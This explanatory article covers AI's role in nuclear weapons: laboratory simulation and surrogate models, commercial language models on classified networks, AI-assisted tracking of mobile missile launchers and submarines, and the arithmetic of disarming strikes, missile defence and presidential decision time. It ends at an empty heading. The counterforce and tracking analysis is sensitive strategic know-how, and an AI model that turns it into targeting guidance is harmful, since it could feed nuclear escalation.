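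Chip makers now design their products mainly for AI, which creates a problem for the laboratories. Physics codes usually need double precision, a number format that keeps about 16 significant digits. Single precision keeps about seven, so 1.00000001 is stored as 1, and subtracting 1 from it gives zero. Such rounding errors can grow over millions of time steps. AI models tolerate them much better, and their developers often choose less precise formats for speed.

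Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* reports that Sandia's computing managers are unsure where they will find suitable chips. By some measures, double-precision performance has declined in NVIDIA's forthcoming Rubin processors, the family that Mission and Vision will use. An NVIDIA director said the company remained committed to scientific computing and wanted a chip that could handle both that and AI.

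Sandia is testing an alternative from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up. The chips passed a set of general supercomputing tests in May 2026, and Sandia planned to decide in the autumn whether to try them on problems closer to its nuclear work. The laboratories' position as customers has weakened. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, as saying, "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace." He said the agency had been the leading buyer of high-performance computing for 30 years but that industry now invests far more in AI.

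### How a fast model can search for designs

AI could reduce the amount of simulation the laboratories need. A common method is to train a surrogate, a machine-learning model that imitates a slow physics code. Engineers run the full code on a limited number of designs and train the surrogate to predict the results from the inputs. They then use the surrogate to search a much larger set of designs and run the full code on the most promising ones.

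The following run times are invented. Suppose engineers want to compare 100,000 versions of a part, and the full code takes 20 hours per version on one-hundredth of a supercomputer.

| Step | Runs | Time per run | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without a surrogate:** full code on every design | 100,000 | 20 hours | 2,000,000 hours |
| **With a surrogate:** full code on training examples | 1,000 | 20 hours | 20,000 hours |
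| Train the surrogate | 1 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Surrogate on every design | 100,000 | 0.01 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Full code on the best 50 | 50 | 20 hours | 1,000 hours |

The surrogate cuts the computing by about 99 per cent. With 100 simulations running at a time, the search would take about ten days instead of more than two years. Almost all the remaining computing goes into producing the training examples, so a surrogate saves nothing if engineers want to compare only 1,000 designs.

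A surrogate learns patterns in its training examples, not the physics behind them. If engineers trained one on the volume of water between 20 and 90 degrees Celsius, it would learn that water expands slightly as it warms. For water at 110 degrees and normal pressure, it would probably predict a little more expansion. Real water would have boiled and taken up more than a thousand times the space. A physics code that included boiling could predict this change, but the surrogate's training data had no examples of it.

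Warheads also change behaviour abruptly past certain thresholds, so a surrogate trained on designs that work well may not predict that a slightly different one would fail. Using the surrogate to search for the highest-scoring designs increases this risk, because the search tends to select any designs it overrates.

Running the full code on the best 50 designs should expose many of these errors, and engineers can add the results to the training data and try again. This check will not recover a good design that the surrogate wrongly rejected. Engineers also need an experiment or past test data to detect errors in the full code, because the surrogate was trained on that code's output and will usually reproduce them.

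Researchers could also use a surrogate to help estimate uncertainty, by varying the properties of an ageing material thousands of times, which might be impossible with the full code. But the rare combinations of properties that cause a failure matter most, and the training set may contain very few of them. Researchers have to include the surrogate's error in the total uncertainty, or the warhead will appear more reliable than the evidence justifies.

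### What NNSA has built with AI

The most concrete public example is Aires Tide, a proof-of-concept flight test vehicle that NNSA (2026) announced in June 2026. NNSA's laboratories developed it with AI, supercomputing and 3D printing. The vehicle measures the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target and is not itself a warhead. NNSA says combining these tools greatly shortened the time from design to flight test and lowered the cost.

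Williams argues in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the same approach could help NNSA respond faster to new threats. Engineers can fly a test vehicle, see what breaks and build another, but under current US practice they cannot test a new warhead by exploding it. Aires Tide is therefore evidence that AI can speed up the engineering of parts that can be tested, but much weaker evidence for claims about the nuclear explosion itself.

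Aires Tide is part of the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative led by the Department of Energy that connects supercomputers, AI and government data. Williams says it will improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. He also wants "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already planned. The aim is similar to that of the responsive infrastructure promised in the 2001 New Triad, but AI is a new means of achieving it.

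He maintains that the ability to produce tailored weapons quickly would discourage Russia and China from introducing new ones, because they could gain no lasting advantage. Russia and China might instead conclude that they need more weapons now, before the United States can build its own. His argument depends on rivals believing that they cannot win the competition, and Aires Tide provides no evidence that they believe this.

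### Commercial language models at the laboratories

In January 2025, OpenAI announced a partnership with the US national laboratories. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that about 15,000 scientists would get access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI described the nuclear part of the work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. It said researchers with security clearances would review how the laboratories used the models.

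By August 2025 Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Researchers from all three NNSA laboratories share the computer. ExecutiveGov lists plutonium ageing among the research areas, which links the project directly to the stockpile.

This confirms that a commercial language model is available for classified nuclear research, but not that anyone has relied on its answers to assess a warhead. A model could help scientists search old test reports, write parts of a simulation program or suggest an experiment. A mistake in any of these tasks could be hard to notice. For example, if the model used the wrong unit in an input file, the simulation might still produce a believable result. Scientists could catch the error by repeating the calculation independently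 and comparing the result with test data.

Los Alamos also expects its future computers to run AI agents. An agent could set up a simulation, study the result and choose what to simulate next, perhaps hundreds of times without a person reviewing each step. That would make it important to record every input and keep the exact version of the model so that another team could reproduce the work.

Commercial suppliers update their products much faster than the laboratories replace warheads. FedScoop reported that Williams told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that purchases taking five to seven years were too slow for AI. NNSA has authorised its first commercial cloud service for secret nuclear weapons data, in collaboration with Amazon Web Services. The service will host the agency's first Genesis Mission work, according to *NNSA’s Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under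 Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026). Faster purchasing would give scientists better tools, but they would have to repeat their checks whenever they replaced a model.

A supplier can also become unavailable for political reasons. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) reports that in February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, another AI company, after it refused to drop restrictions on military use of its Claude model. It is unclear how the order affected the nuclear laboratories. A laboratory whose methods depended on one company's model could lose access to it partway through a long study.

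### Stockpile computing and command computing

None of these machines is used in the minutes between a missile warning and a president's decision. Stockpile simulations support judgements, made over weeks or months, about whether a weapon would work. Warning and planning systems have to establish what an opponent is doing and which US forces are ready. If El Capitan broke down during an attack, crews could still receive and carry out a launch order. Williams similarly distinguishes using AI to design and build warheads from decisions about their use, which he says belong to the president alone.

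Estimates of reliability link the two kinds of computing. Suppose planners believe a warhead has a 90 per cent chance of working. If failures are independent, sending two gives a 99 per cent chance that at least one will work. But if a simulation has missed a fault that affects every warhead of that type, both could fail for the same reason. The stockpile includes several types of warhead, which limits the damage from such an error as long as they do not share the fault. The error would enter the war plan long before a crisis, and there would be no time to correct it during one.

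### Large-scale computing for war planning

Much less is public about the computers the military uses to plan a nuclear war. The Air Force requested $6.4 million for STRATCOM's planning equipment in fiscal year 2026, about 1 per cent of El Capitan's price. Secret budgets or shared computers could change that comparison.

War planning may not need a supercomputer. The Air Force and Navy study conventional campaigns with a program called the Synthetic Theater Operations Research Model, which includes chance events such as whether a missile hits. Analysts run it many times to see the range of possible outcomes. The runs are independent, so analysts can divide them among ordinary servers, whereas the parts of a warhead simulation must constantly exchange data.

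More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they do not correct a wrong assumption. If a campaign model assumes that an opponent will never use nuclear weapons after losing its radars, a million runs will all show that attacking the radars is safe. Physicists can check part of a warhead code against more than 1,000 explosions, but analysts have no record of a war between nuclear-armed great powers to check an escalation model against.

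The laboratories' work overlaps most clearly with war planning in the study of weapon effects. Republic World reports that Sandia simulates how one nuclear warhead's explosion would affect another nearby. Planners need to know this because the first explosion at a target could destroy a second warhead arriving soon afterwards. They can use the results to decide how far apart in time the warheads should arrive.

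Axios reported that El Capitan would also run "a variety of other unspecified simulations", which could include work on war plans. The public record contains no confirmed case of a laboratory supercomputer choosing targets or simulating a whole nuclear campaign for STRATCOM.

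## What better tracking of missiles and submarines does to deterrence

Mobile missile launchers and submarines survive an attack because the attacker does not know where they are. AI could weaken that protection by combining satellite images, radio signals and sonar recordings faster than people can. A country that knew where all its opponent's hidden weapons were might believe it could strike first without retaliation.

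AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that such a strike would have to prevent a launch under attack while also destroying the victim's submarines and mobile launchers. Russia and China have mobile launchers but the United States does not, so tools for hunting them mainly threaten those two countries and smaller ones such as North Korea.

### Finding a mobile missile

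A mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle that carries a ballistic missile, raises it upright and fires it. According to the newsletter writer pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime. In a crisis, the crews could drive them into the countryside, where an attacker would have to track them.

Ordinary satellite cameras are poorly suited to tracking mobile missile launchers. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a commercial group of 21 satellites that photographs a given place about six times a day. In the four hours between pictures, a launcher averaging 50 kilometres an hour could drive 200 kilometres. Cameras also need daylight and a fairly clear sky, and over land they have both for only about 30 per cent of the year.

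Radar works at night and through cloud. One kind builds up a detailed image as the satellite moves, and another picks out moving vehicles by the change in frequency of their echoes. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking launchers. It would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, but each surveys only about a hundredth of the area that one large satellite would. Matching the 21 large satellites would take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost $10 billion to $21 billion before launch, replacement and data processing.

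Following a vehicle is harder than photographing the area around it. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis, MacDonald estimated that tracking launchers by radar would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. He found that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat this tracking.

Other data could narrow the search. A group of satellites can locate a radio transmitter by comparing the signals each one receives. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the "digital exhaust" that people leave behind, such as the data a mobile phone exchanges with a mast. Software could learn a missile unit's normal routine and detect a change. A crew that left its phones behind might still attract attention if all the phones stopped moving on the same morning.

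AI is probably most useful for cueing, which means using data from one sensor to decide where to point another. A burst of radio traffic might suggest that a unit has left its garrison. Software would compare this with old images and the local roads, pick a few likely hiding places, and direct a radar satellite or drone to them. A second model would check whether the object in the new image was a launcher, and if so, planners would pass its position to a weapon. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a 2020 study from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argues that progress will come from such combinations and not from any single sensor.

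The defender can interfere with every step of tracking. Crews can use landlines instead of radios, park under camouflage and set out decoys. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet project of the 1980s to fit an ICBM inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite images, analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads. AI can also help the defender, for example by generating fake radio traffic for hundreds of cheap transmitters.

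The sensors exist, and the Pentagon has funded research on linking them. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program to Find Hidden Nuclear Missiles* reports growing spending on AI to anticipate launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. No public evidence shows that the whole system works against a nuclear power that has dispersed its launchers and is trying to hide them.

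### Finding a submarine

The main tool for finding submarines is passive sonar, which listens for the sound of machinery and propellers. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that the software must decide whether each faint sound is a submarine or background noise. A search of a large area can involve millions of these decisions an hour. If the software mistook noise for a submarine once in every 100,000 decisions, a million decisions an hour would produce ten false alarms an hour. As with missile warning, adjusting the software to produce fewer false alarms would also make it miss more real submarines.

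The size of the ocean is a separate obstacle. If a searcher and a submarine both move unpredictably, a standard formula gives the chance of at least one detection:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−w × v × t / A)

Here *w* is the width of the strip the sensor covers, *v* the searcher's speed, *t* the time and *A* the area. Suppose a searcher travels at 18.5 kilometres an hour (10 knots) and detects anything within 10 kilometres on either side. The table shows how long the searcher would need for a 95 per cent chance of detecting one submarine. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes no false alarms.

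| Search area | Searchers | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Open ocean, 30 million square km | 1 | 28 years |
| Open ocean, 30 million square km | 100 | About 100 days |
| Coastal sea, 500,000 square km | 10 | 17 days |

The first two rows resemble the problem of finding US missile submarines, which Stefanick says can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. The last row is closer to finding Chinese or Russian ones, which stay nearer home. China and Russia compensate by defending those waters with aircraft, ships and attack submarines. In either case, the attacker would have to keep track of every submarine until the moment of the strike, so a single detection would not be enough.

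Better algorithms cannot recover a submarine's sound once it has faded into the background noise. Passive sonar ranges appear to be shrinking as submarines become quieter, and Stefanick notes that nuclear submarines occasionally collide because neither crew detects the other. A British and a French missile submarine collided this way in the Atlantic in 2009. Warmer seas may shorten ranges further in most of the areas examined in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024). Active sonar, which sends out pulses and listens for echoes, can find a quiet submarine, but the submarine can hear the pulses from much farther away than the sonar can detect it, and can keep its distance.

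Sensors that do not use sound have their own limits. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a fast, shallow submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres would leave no detectable surface waves. It would still disturb the Earth's magnetic field, but only a nearby sensor could detect the disturbance.

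China is trying to overcome these limits with a network it calls Transparent Ocean. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a congressional commission that the plan uses AI to combine data from seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites. Chinese researchers have also tested a magnetic sensor carried by a drone. Horowitz thinks the network is still in development and is unlikely to make the ocean fully transparent, because communicating underwater is difficult. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, see more progress. They cite an exercise in August 2025 in which Chinese and Russian forces shared tracks in real time, although sharing a track is easier than finding a quiet submarine.

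Predictions for the next decade differ sharply. A 2025 article published by City St George's, a London university, suggests that AI and connected sensors might make the oceans transparent by the 2030s. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles claim such a system could cut enemy submarines' survival rate to 5 per cent. It also cites two British analysts, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, who say this would require several layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the sounds of particular submarines.

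Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually, and he considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. His conclusion is more convincing than forecasts that the oceans will become transparent, because it rests on what each technology can detect, while the forecasts assume that a large network will work once built. Cote (2019) also judged current fears of detection unfounded for US submarines, as earlier fears had been.

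### How many launchers would survive

Even very good tracking may not be good enough for a disarming strike. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent:

average number of survivors = 100 × (1 − p)

chance that none survives = p^100

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
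|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker who can destroy 95 per cent of the launchers is almost certain to face retaliation. At 99 per cent, at least one missile would still probably survive. To destroy 99 per cent, an attacker who has to find, identify, track and hit each launcher needs each of those four steps to work about 99.75 per cent of the time.

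Assuming that tracking failures are independent simplifies the calculation but is unrealistic. If the tracking system has a 99 per cent success rate nine times out of ten, but only 59 per cent the tenth time because the defender has changed its radios or camouflage, the average is still 95 per cent and an average of five launchers still survive. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 to about 33 per cent, and the chance that around 41 survive is one in ten. Correlated failures therefore make both complete success and disaster more likely, which a leader who saw only the average would not know.

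Decoys force the attacker to spread its weapons. If the defender adds 100 convincing decoys to 100 real launchers and the attacker has only 100 weapons, each real launcher has a 50 per cent chance of being targeted. If each weapon has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its target, about 52 real launchers would survive.

Information about a mobile launcher's location goes out of date as the launcher moves. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position when a missile arrives half an hour later. That is an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, covering that area would take at least 100 warheads. Reducing the time between the last sighting and the missile's arrival to ten minutes would cut the number to about 11. In practice, the attacker might need fewer, because roads and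 terrain would limit where the launcher could go.

The attacker also cannot measure *p* in advance. It would need about 300 realistic trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is at least 99 per cent. It could practise against its own vehicles or follow the opponent's launchers during exercises, but Fetter and Sankaran point out that countries may not use all their countermeasures in peacetime. The attacker might have time to learn them during a long conventional war, but probably not in the days before a nuclear war.

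The same formula shows a different risk for submarines. The United States has only four or five on hard alert at a time. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of five boats, it would have a 77 per cent chance of destroying them all. Missile submarines are safe because each one is very unlikely to be found, and their small number would give little protection if that changed. A breakthrough that exposed one boat might also expose all the others of the same design.

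### Left-of-launch operations and the war against Iran

Left-of-launch operations try to stop a missile before its crew fires it, through cyberattack, sabotage or a strike on the launcher. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted more affordable missile defence. The Pentagon's 2019 missile defence review then included attacks on launchers as part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and protective measures such as hardening. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability and warned that Russia and China would not accept that it was defensive.

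The argument became more urgent in 2026 with Operation Epic Fury, the joint US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, in which US forces used AI to find targets. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader and severely damaged its missile production. The New Republic argues that the same technology is now coming to the nuclear forces, and that leaders may be tempted to strike a nuclear power's missiles first if intelligence makes the attack look easy.

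The war gives limited support to this argument. Leaders' residences and factories are easier to find than moving launchers, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The better evidence about launchers comes from Israel's earlier campaign against Iran in June 2025. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and the next waves contained only tens, according to *Is the Hunt Back On?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers and prevented a barrage of 1,000 missiles.

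That was a remarkable success in a conventional war, but the 120 launchers were only a third of Iran's force. Israel had spent years gathering intelligence and had smuggled attack drones into the country, yet by its own count about 240 launchers remained. In a nuclear war, leaving that many would have been a catastrophe for the attacker.

The New Republic also examines Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract for AI decision software. Its product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and about 25,000 of them (78 per cent) were accurate. This figure cannot be used as a value for *p* because it covers many kinds of prediction, and some, such as predicting that a base will stay quiet tomorrow, are much easier than locating a hidden launcher.

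Rhombus says its software can also calm a crisis. Company officials told Politico that it had helped defuse a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. Outsiders cannot verify this, but the mechanism is plausible, since images showing that an opponent is not preparing an attack can discourage a country from attacking first.

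### Does better tracking deter or provoke?

Supporters of counterforce make two main arguments. The first, known as damage limitation, is that if nuclear war is about to happen anyway, destroying 95 of 100 launchers could save a great many people even though five survive. The second is that an opponent who doubts its own weapons would survive may be less willing to make nuclear threats. Fetter and Sankaran add that better surveillance has a benefit apart from any attack. It makes it easier to count weapons and check compliance with arms treaties, so governments have less reason to assume the worst.

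FPRI's study focuses on how an opponent would respond to better tracking. According to the study, the most likely response is a larger nuclear arsenal, followed by deception and a greater readiness to fire early. In an article quoted by The New Republic, Shanahan warned that using AI to continuously monitor other countries' nuclear forces would be especially destabilising.

Dispersing mobile launchers in a crisis protects them but can make the crisis worse. Fetter and Sankaran explain that an attacker who could detect launchers preparing to leave their garrisons might see a last chance to strike before they scattered. According to FPRI, no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, so nobody knows how an opponent would interpret the move. A government might intend it as protection or as a signal of resolve, but its opponent might read it as preparation for an attack.

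These effects can occur even without good tracking. An attacker will hesitate if it is unsure that *p* is high enough, but the defender has to worry that *p* might be. Two cautious sides can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same sensors, and the defender may build more weapons to guard against a strike the attacker would not dare to launch.

The case for damage limitation is strongest against a small arsenal whose owner cannot easily expand it, and weaker against China or Russia, which can add warheads, decoys and launchers. If China doubled its launchers from 100 to 200, a tracking system with a 95 per cent success rate would leave ten surviving launchers instead of five.

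### How China and Russia have responded

China's nuclear expansion looks at first like a direct response to better tracking. It is building about 350 new ICBM silos, and its strategists have voiced growing concern about US non-nuclear weapons. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on surviving an attack.

CSIS estimated how much of China's force would survive a US nuclear strike, using a model that the scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020. None of the current silos would survive. In 2035, only two or three silo-based missiles would survive, even if China fully armed its new silo fields. Very few mobile missiles would survive a strike in peacetime. On high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 mobile launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. These estimates are more pessimistic for China than MacDonald's study of radar tracking,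 partly because Wu's model assumes that launchers disperse to underground sites, which are easier to find and watch than moving vehicles.

Researchers outside government found China's silos in commercial satellite images, so building them would be a strange response if China feared only that the United States could find its launchers. Silos make more sense as a way to use up the attacker's warheads, or if China plans to launch under attack. CSIS says China would need a more mature system and better warning to launch under attack, as it has only three early-warning satellites. China may also want the status of a great nuclear power. Its build-up therefore fits the prediction that tracking leads to more weapons, but does not prove it.

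The evidence on how easily China's missile submarines can be found is mixed. CSIS describes the Type 094 as far noisier than US and Russian missile submarines and expects it to stay in protected waters, from which its missiles could not reach most of the United States. Stefanick is less certain, citing Chinese claims that the boats are about as quiet as an older class of US attack submarine, and a retired US Navy intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that the Navy could not be sure of finding the Chinese boats in a crisis.

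Russia has kept the Soviet practice of placing its missile submarines in defended home waters, in the Arctic and off its Pacific coast. Its new Borei-class boats are also quieter. The US Navy openly planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines in 1986, and a naval analyst whom Stefanick quotes wrote in 2020 that the Navy was again considering attacks in Russia's protected waters. Attack submarines sent there to fight Russia's conventional navy could also seem to threaten its missile submarines, since Russia might not be able to tell which boats they were looking for.

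Russia's other answers include Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would pass beneath any missile defence, and Perimeter, a Soviet-era system for ordering retaliation after an attack on the leadership. Both make it harder for an attacker to escape retaliation, but they don't reduce the risk of a mistake in a crisis.

### Golden Dome as a filter

A strike that would leave the enemy with five missiles may look more attractive to a country that expects to shoot those five down. Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, is therefore closely connected to the tracking of mobile launchers, even though officials present the shield as a defence.

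According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success. The table assumes that each missile carries one warhead and no decoys, that the interceptors succeed or fail independently, and that commanders spread them as evenly as possible across the incoming missiles.

| Warheads approaching | Interceptors per warhead | Expected to get through | Chance of stopping all |
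|---|---|---|---|
| 100, with no prior strike | 0 or 1 | 76 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 or 2 | 10 | Close to 0 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 5, after a 95% successful strike | 8 or 9 | Less than 0.01 | Over 99% |

A missile defence that would be almost useless against China's full nuclear force appears able to stop nearly all the warheads that would survive an attack. This is why China can object to a system that could not stop a Chinese first strike. CSIS notes that the 30 or so warheads it expects to survive on high alert are within the range that supporters of missile defence want future systems to handle. China has described Golden Dome as a search for "absolute security".

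However, the last row is too optimistic to base a war plan on. Real missiles would carry decoys, and a flaw in the interceptors could make them all miss. The estimate also depends on *p*, which the attacker is unsure of. If the strike unexpectedly left 41 launchers, their missiles would overwhelm the defence.

Golden Dome's planned space-based interceptors would try to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, before the missiles can release decoys. The engines burn for only a few minutes, and interceptors in low orbit constantly circle the Earth, so at any moment most would be too far away to reach a missile in time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs* puts the number needed for thin coverage at hundreds for North Korea and a thousand or more for larger regions.

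Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that a space-based constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat and the interceptors' design. It would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the government would have to keep replacing satellites as they fell out of orbit. They think Russia and China could readily develop effective countermeasures. For example, a missile whose engines burn out sooner gives the interceptors less time to reach it.

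Pimpale argues that AI could lower production costs enough for a superpower to afford about 100,000 space-based interceptors. That is speculation about future costs, and cheaper manufacturing would also help Russia and China build more missiles and decoys. Opponents may still respond to a plan for such interceptors long before the system works, because building a new missile force takes many years.

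### What the same tools do to US forces

Better tracking changes little for US ICBMs, because every opponent already knows where the silos are. CSIS suggests defending the silos with short-range interceptors that could protect a missile field but not a city. The interceptors would make a first strike on the United States harder without threatening China's ability to retaliate against US cities.

Better tracking could weaken US missile submarines more than the other two legs of the triad, but they are also the hardest leg to track. Horowitz's warning to Congress mostly concerns US attack submarines operating near Taiwan, within reach of Chinese seabed sensors. Missile submarines can stay far from those waters. Stefanick expects new sensors to protect missile submarines more than they threaten them, because a navy can install and maintain sensors more easily near its own coast than across a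 distant ocean. Missile submarines are easier to see in port and on the surface as they leave, so the Navy guards them until they reach a safe place to dive.

Bombers face the most immediate danger. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked 40 aircraft, including strategic bombers, using small drones hidden in lorries parked near Russian air bases. CSIS cites expert estimates that the operation may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's usable strategic bombers. The United States keeps its nuclear-capable bombers at only three bases, and CSIS warns that they have very little protection against such an attack. Shelters, defences against drones and more airfields for dispersal would help.

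Satellite cameras alone would not give an attacker a continuous view of US bomber and missile submarine bases. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather records for two of the bomber bases and both submarine bases, and found that all four were visible at once for only 64 hours, or 0.7 per cent of the year. Radar satellites could fill many of the gaps. The people who work at the bases may be easier to follow than the weapons, and Shaw and colleagues warn that an opponent could use commercial data to identify and target these workers. If many members of a bomber unit cancelled their leave and drove to work at night, data from their phones might reveal an alert before any aircraft moved.

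Some of the same technology would make US forces harder to disable. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that with 30,000 communication satellites in low orbit, about two dozen would be high above any point on Earth, so an attacker could not cut off communication with submarines and bombers by destroying a few large satellites. Pavel and Trotti's advice to keep all three legs of the triad still applies, because drones that threaten parked bombers cannot find submarines.

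## Decision time and automated retaliation

A president who trusts that some submarines would survive can wait for a nuclear attack to land before choosing a response. To keep the 400 land-based missiles from being destroyed in their silos, the president would have to order their launch before the incoming warheads arrived. This deadline is the reason for most warnings that leaders have too little time to decide, and for proposals to automate retaliation.

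### The time budget

Decision time is the part of a missile's flight that remains after subtracting the time the military needs to assess the attack and carry out an order:

decision time = flight time − detection and assessment − transmission and launch

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, give rough flight times of 30 minutes for a land-based ICBM and 15 minutes for a submarine-launched missile. Both writers are US deterrence specialists who argue that leaders are running out of time. A submarine close to its target could strike sooner, so the table also includes a 12-minute flight. The table uses invented working times of five minutes for crews to send the order and launch, and either ten or five minutes to detect and assess the attack.

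| Flight time | Decision time if assessment takes 10 minutes | Decision time if assessment takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 15 minutes | None | 5 minutes |
| 12 minutes | None (3 minutes short) | 2 minutes |

Halving the assessment saves five minutes in every case, but the president does not always get all five. With a 12-minute flight, three of those minutes cover the shortfall, leaving the president two, barely enough to hear what has happened. Some weapons would leave even less time. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, four minutes before even the faster process in the table would finish.

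The president may have less time to decide than the table suggests. Lowther and McGiffin wrote in 2019 that a president might have six minutes at most. Their follow-up article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (War on the Rocks, 2024), quotes an estimate of less than ten minutes, during which the president might also be moving to a bunker or an aircraft. They add that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so the president would be doing all this for the first time.

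There may also be more than one deadline, because a submarine-launched missile could hit Washington well before ICBMs reached the silos in Montana. Getting the president out of Washington would then gain time without faster software.

### Why there is a deadline

Launch under attack creates the deadline, because by waiting the president would lose only the weapons that the attack destroyed. Those are up to 400 warheads on ICBMs and any bombers still on the ground. The submarines on hard alert, with some 360 to 450 warheads, would still be available an hour or a day after the attack. If the president planned to retaliate with the submarines, the time limit would depend on how long NC3 could keep communicating with them.

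Strategists call this policy riding out an attack. Lowther and McGiffin consider it as an alternative to automation, but object that it would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans, and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders and much of its arsenal and command system. The objection about deaths is weaker than it sounds, because an earlier launch would not stop warheads already in flight, although it might destroy weapons the attacker had held back. The danger to leaders and communications is more serious, since a surviving submarine cannot retaliate if its crew never receives an order.

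In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to Lowther and McGiffin, O'Brien (2019) suggests several ways to reduce that danger and make waiting safer, none of which requires AI. The government could rely on mobile command posts and backup communications, or equip the next Air Force One to refuel in the air so the president could stay aloft longer. It could also send each missile submarine to sea with a "Letter of Last Resort", a sealed instruction for the captain to open if an attack has destroyed the government.

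The Soviet Union had many missiles in silos but, by one account, did not plan to launch them on warning alone. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a specialist website, published notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet government's Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Khromov wrote that the main option was to ride out an attack before retaliating, partly because this gave leaders more time. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union added the ability to launch during an attack, but only after the first warheads had exploded on its territory. This required missiles that could survive nearby explosions, so engineers hardened the R-36M2, a large ICBM, to fly through a mushroom cloud. Khromov said the programme cost as much as building hardened silos had in the early 1970s.

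Soviet leaders who received a warning could issue a "preliminary command". This command made a launch physically possible, presumably by removing some safety locks, and authorised the military to retaliate if certain conditions were met. One condition appears to have been a confirmed nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If so, satellite data alone could not have triggered a launch, and the 1983 false alarm was less dangerous than people usually believe.

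*Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives a less certain account of Russia today. President Putin has described a scenario that looks like launch on warning, but geography still prevents Russia's early-warning system from giving its leaders enough time for that. The Soviet approach meant losing some missiles in exchange for near-certainty that an attack was real. The United States could do the same only if its silos, missiles and command links kept working while warheads were landing.

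Many nuclear decisions do not face this deadline. The Livermore laboratory report *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022) treats a regional conventional war as the most likely route to nuclear use. It identifies five decisions in such a war, from whether to send a nuclear signal to whether to escalate to all-out nuclear war. A president deciding how to answer a single nuclear strike on an overseas base could take a day to think without losing the ICBMs. Good intelligence about the opponent's intentions would matter much more for that decision than software that saves five minutes.

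### Where saved minutes go

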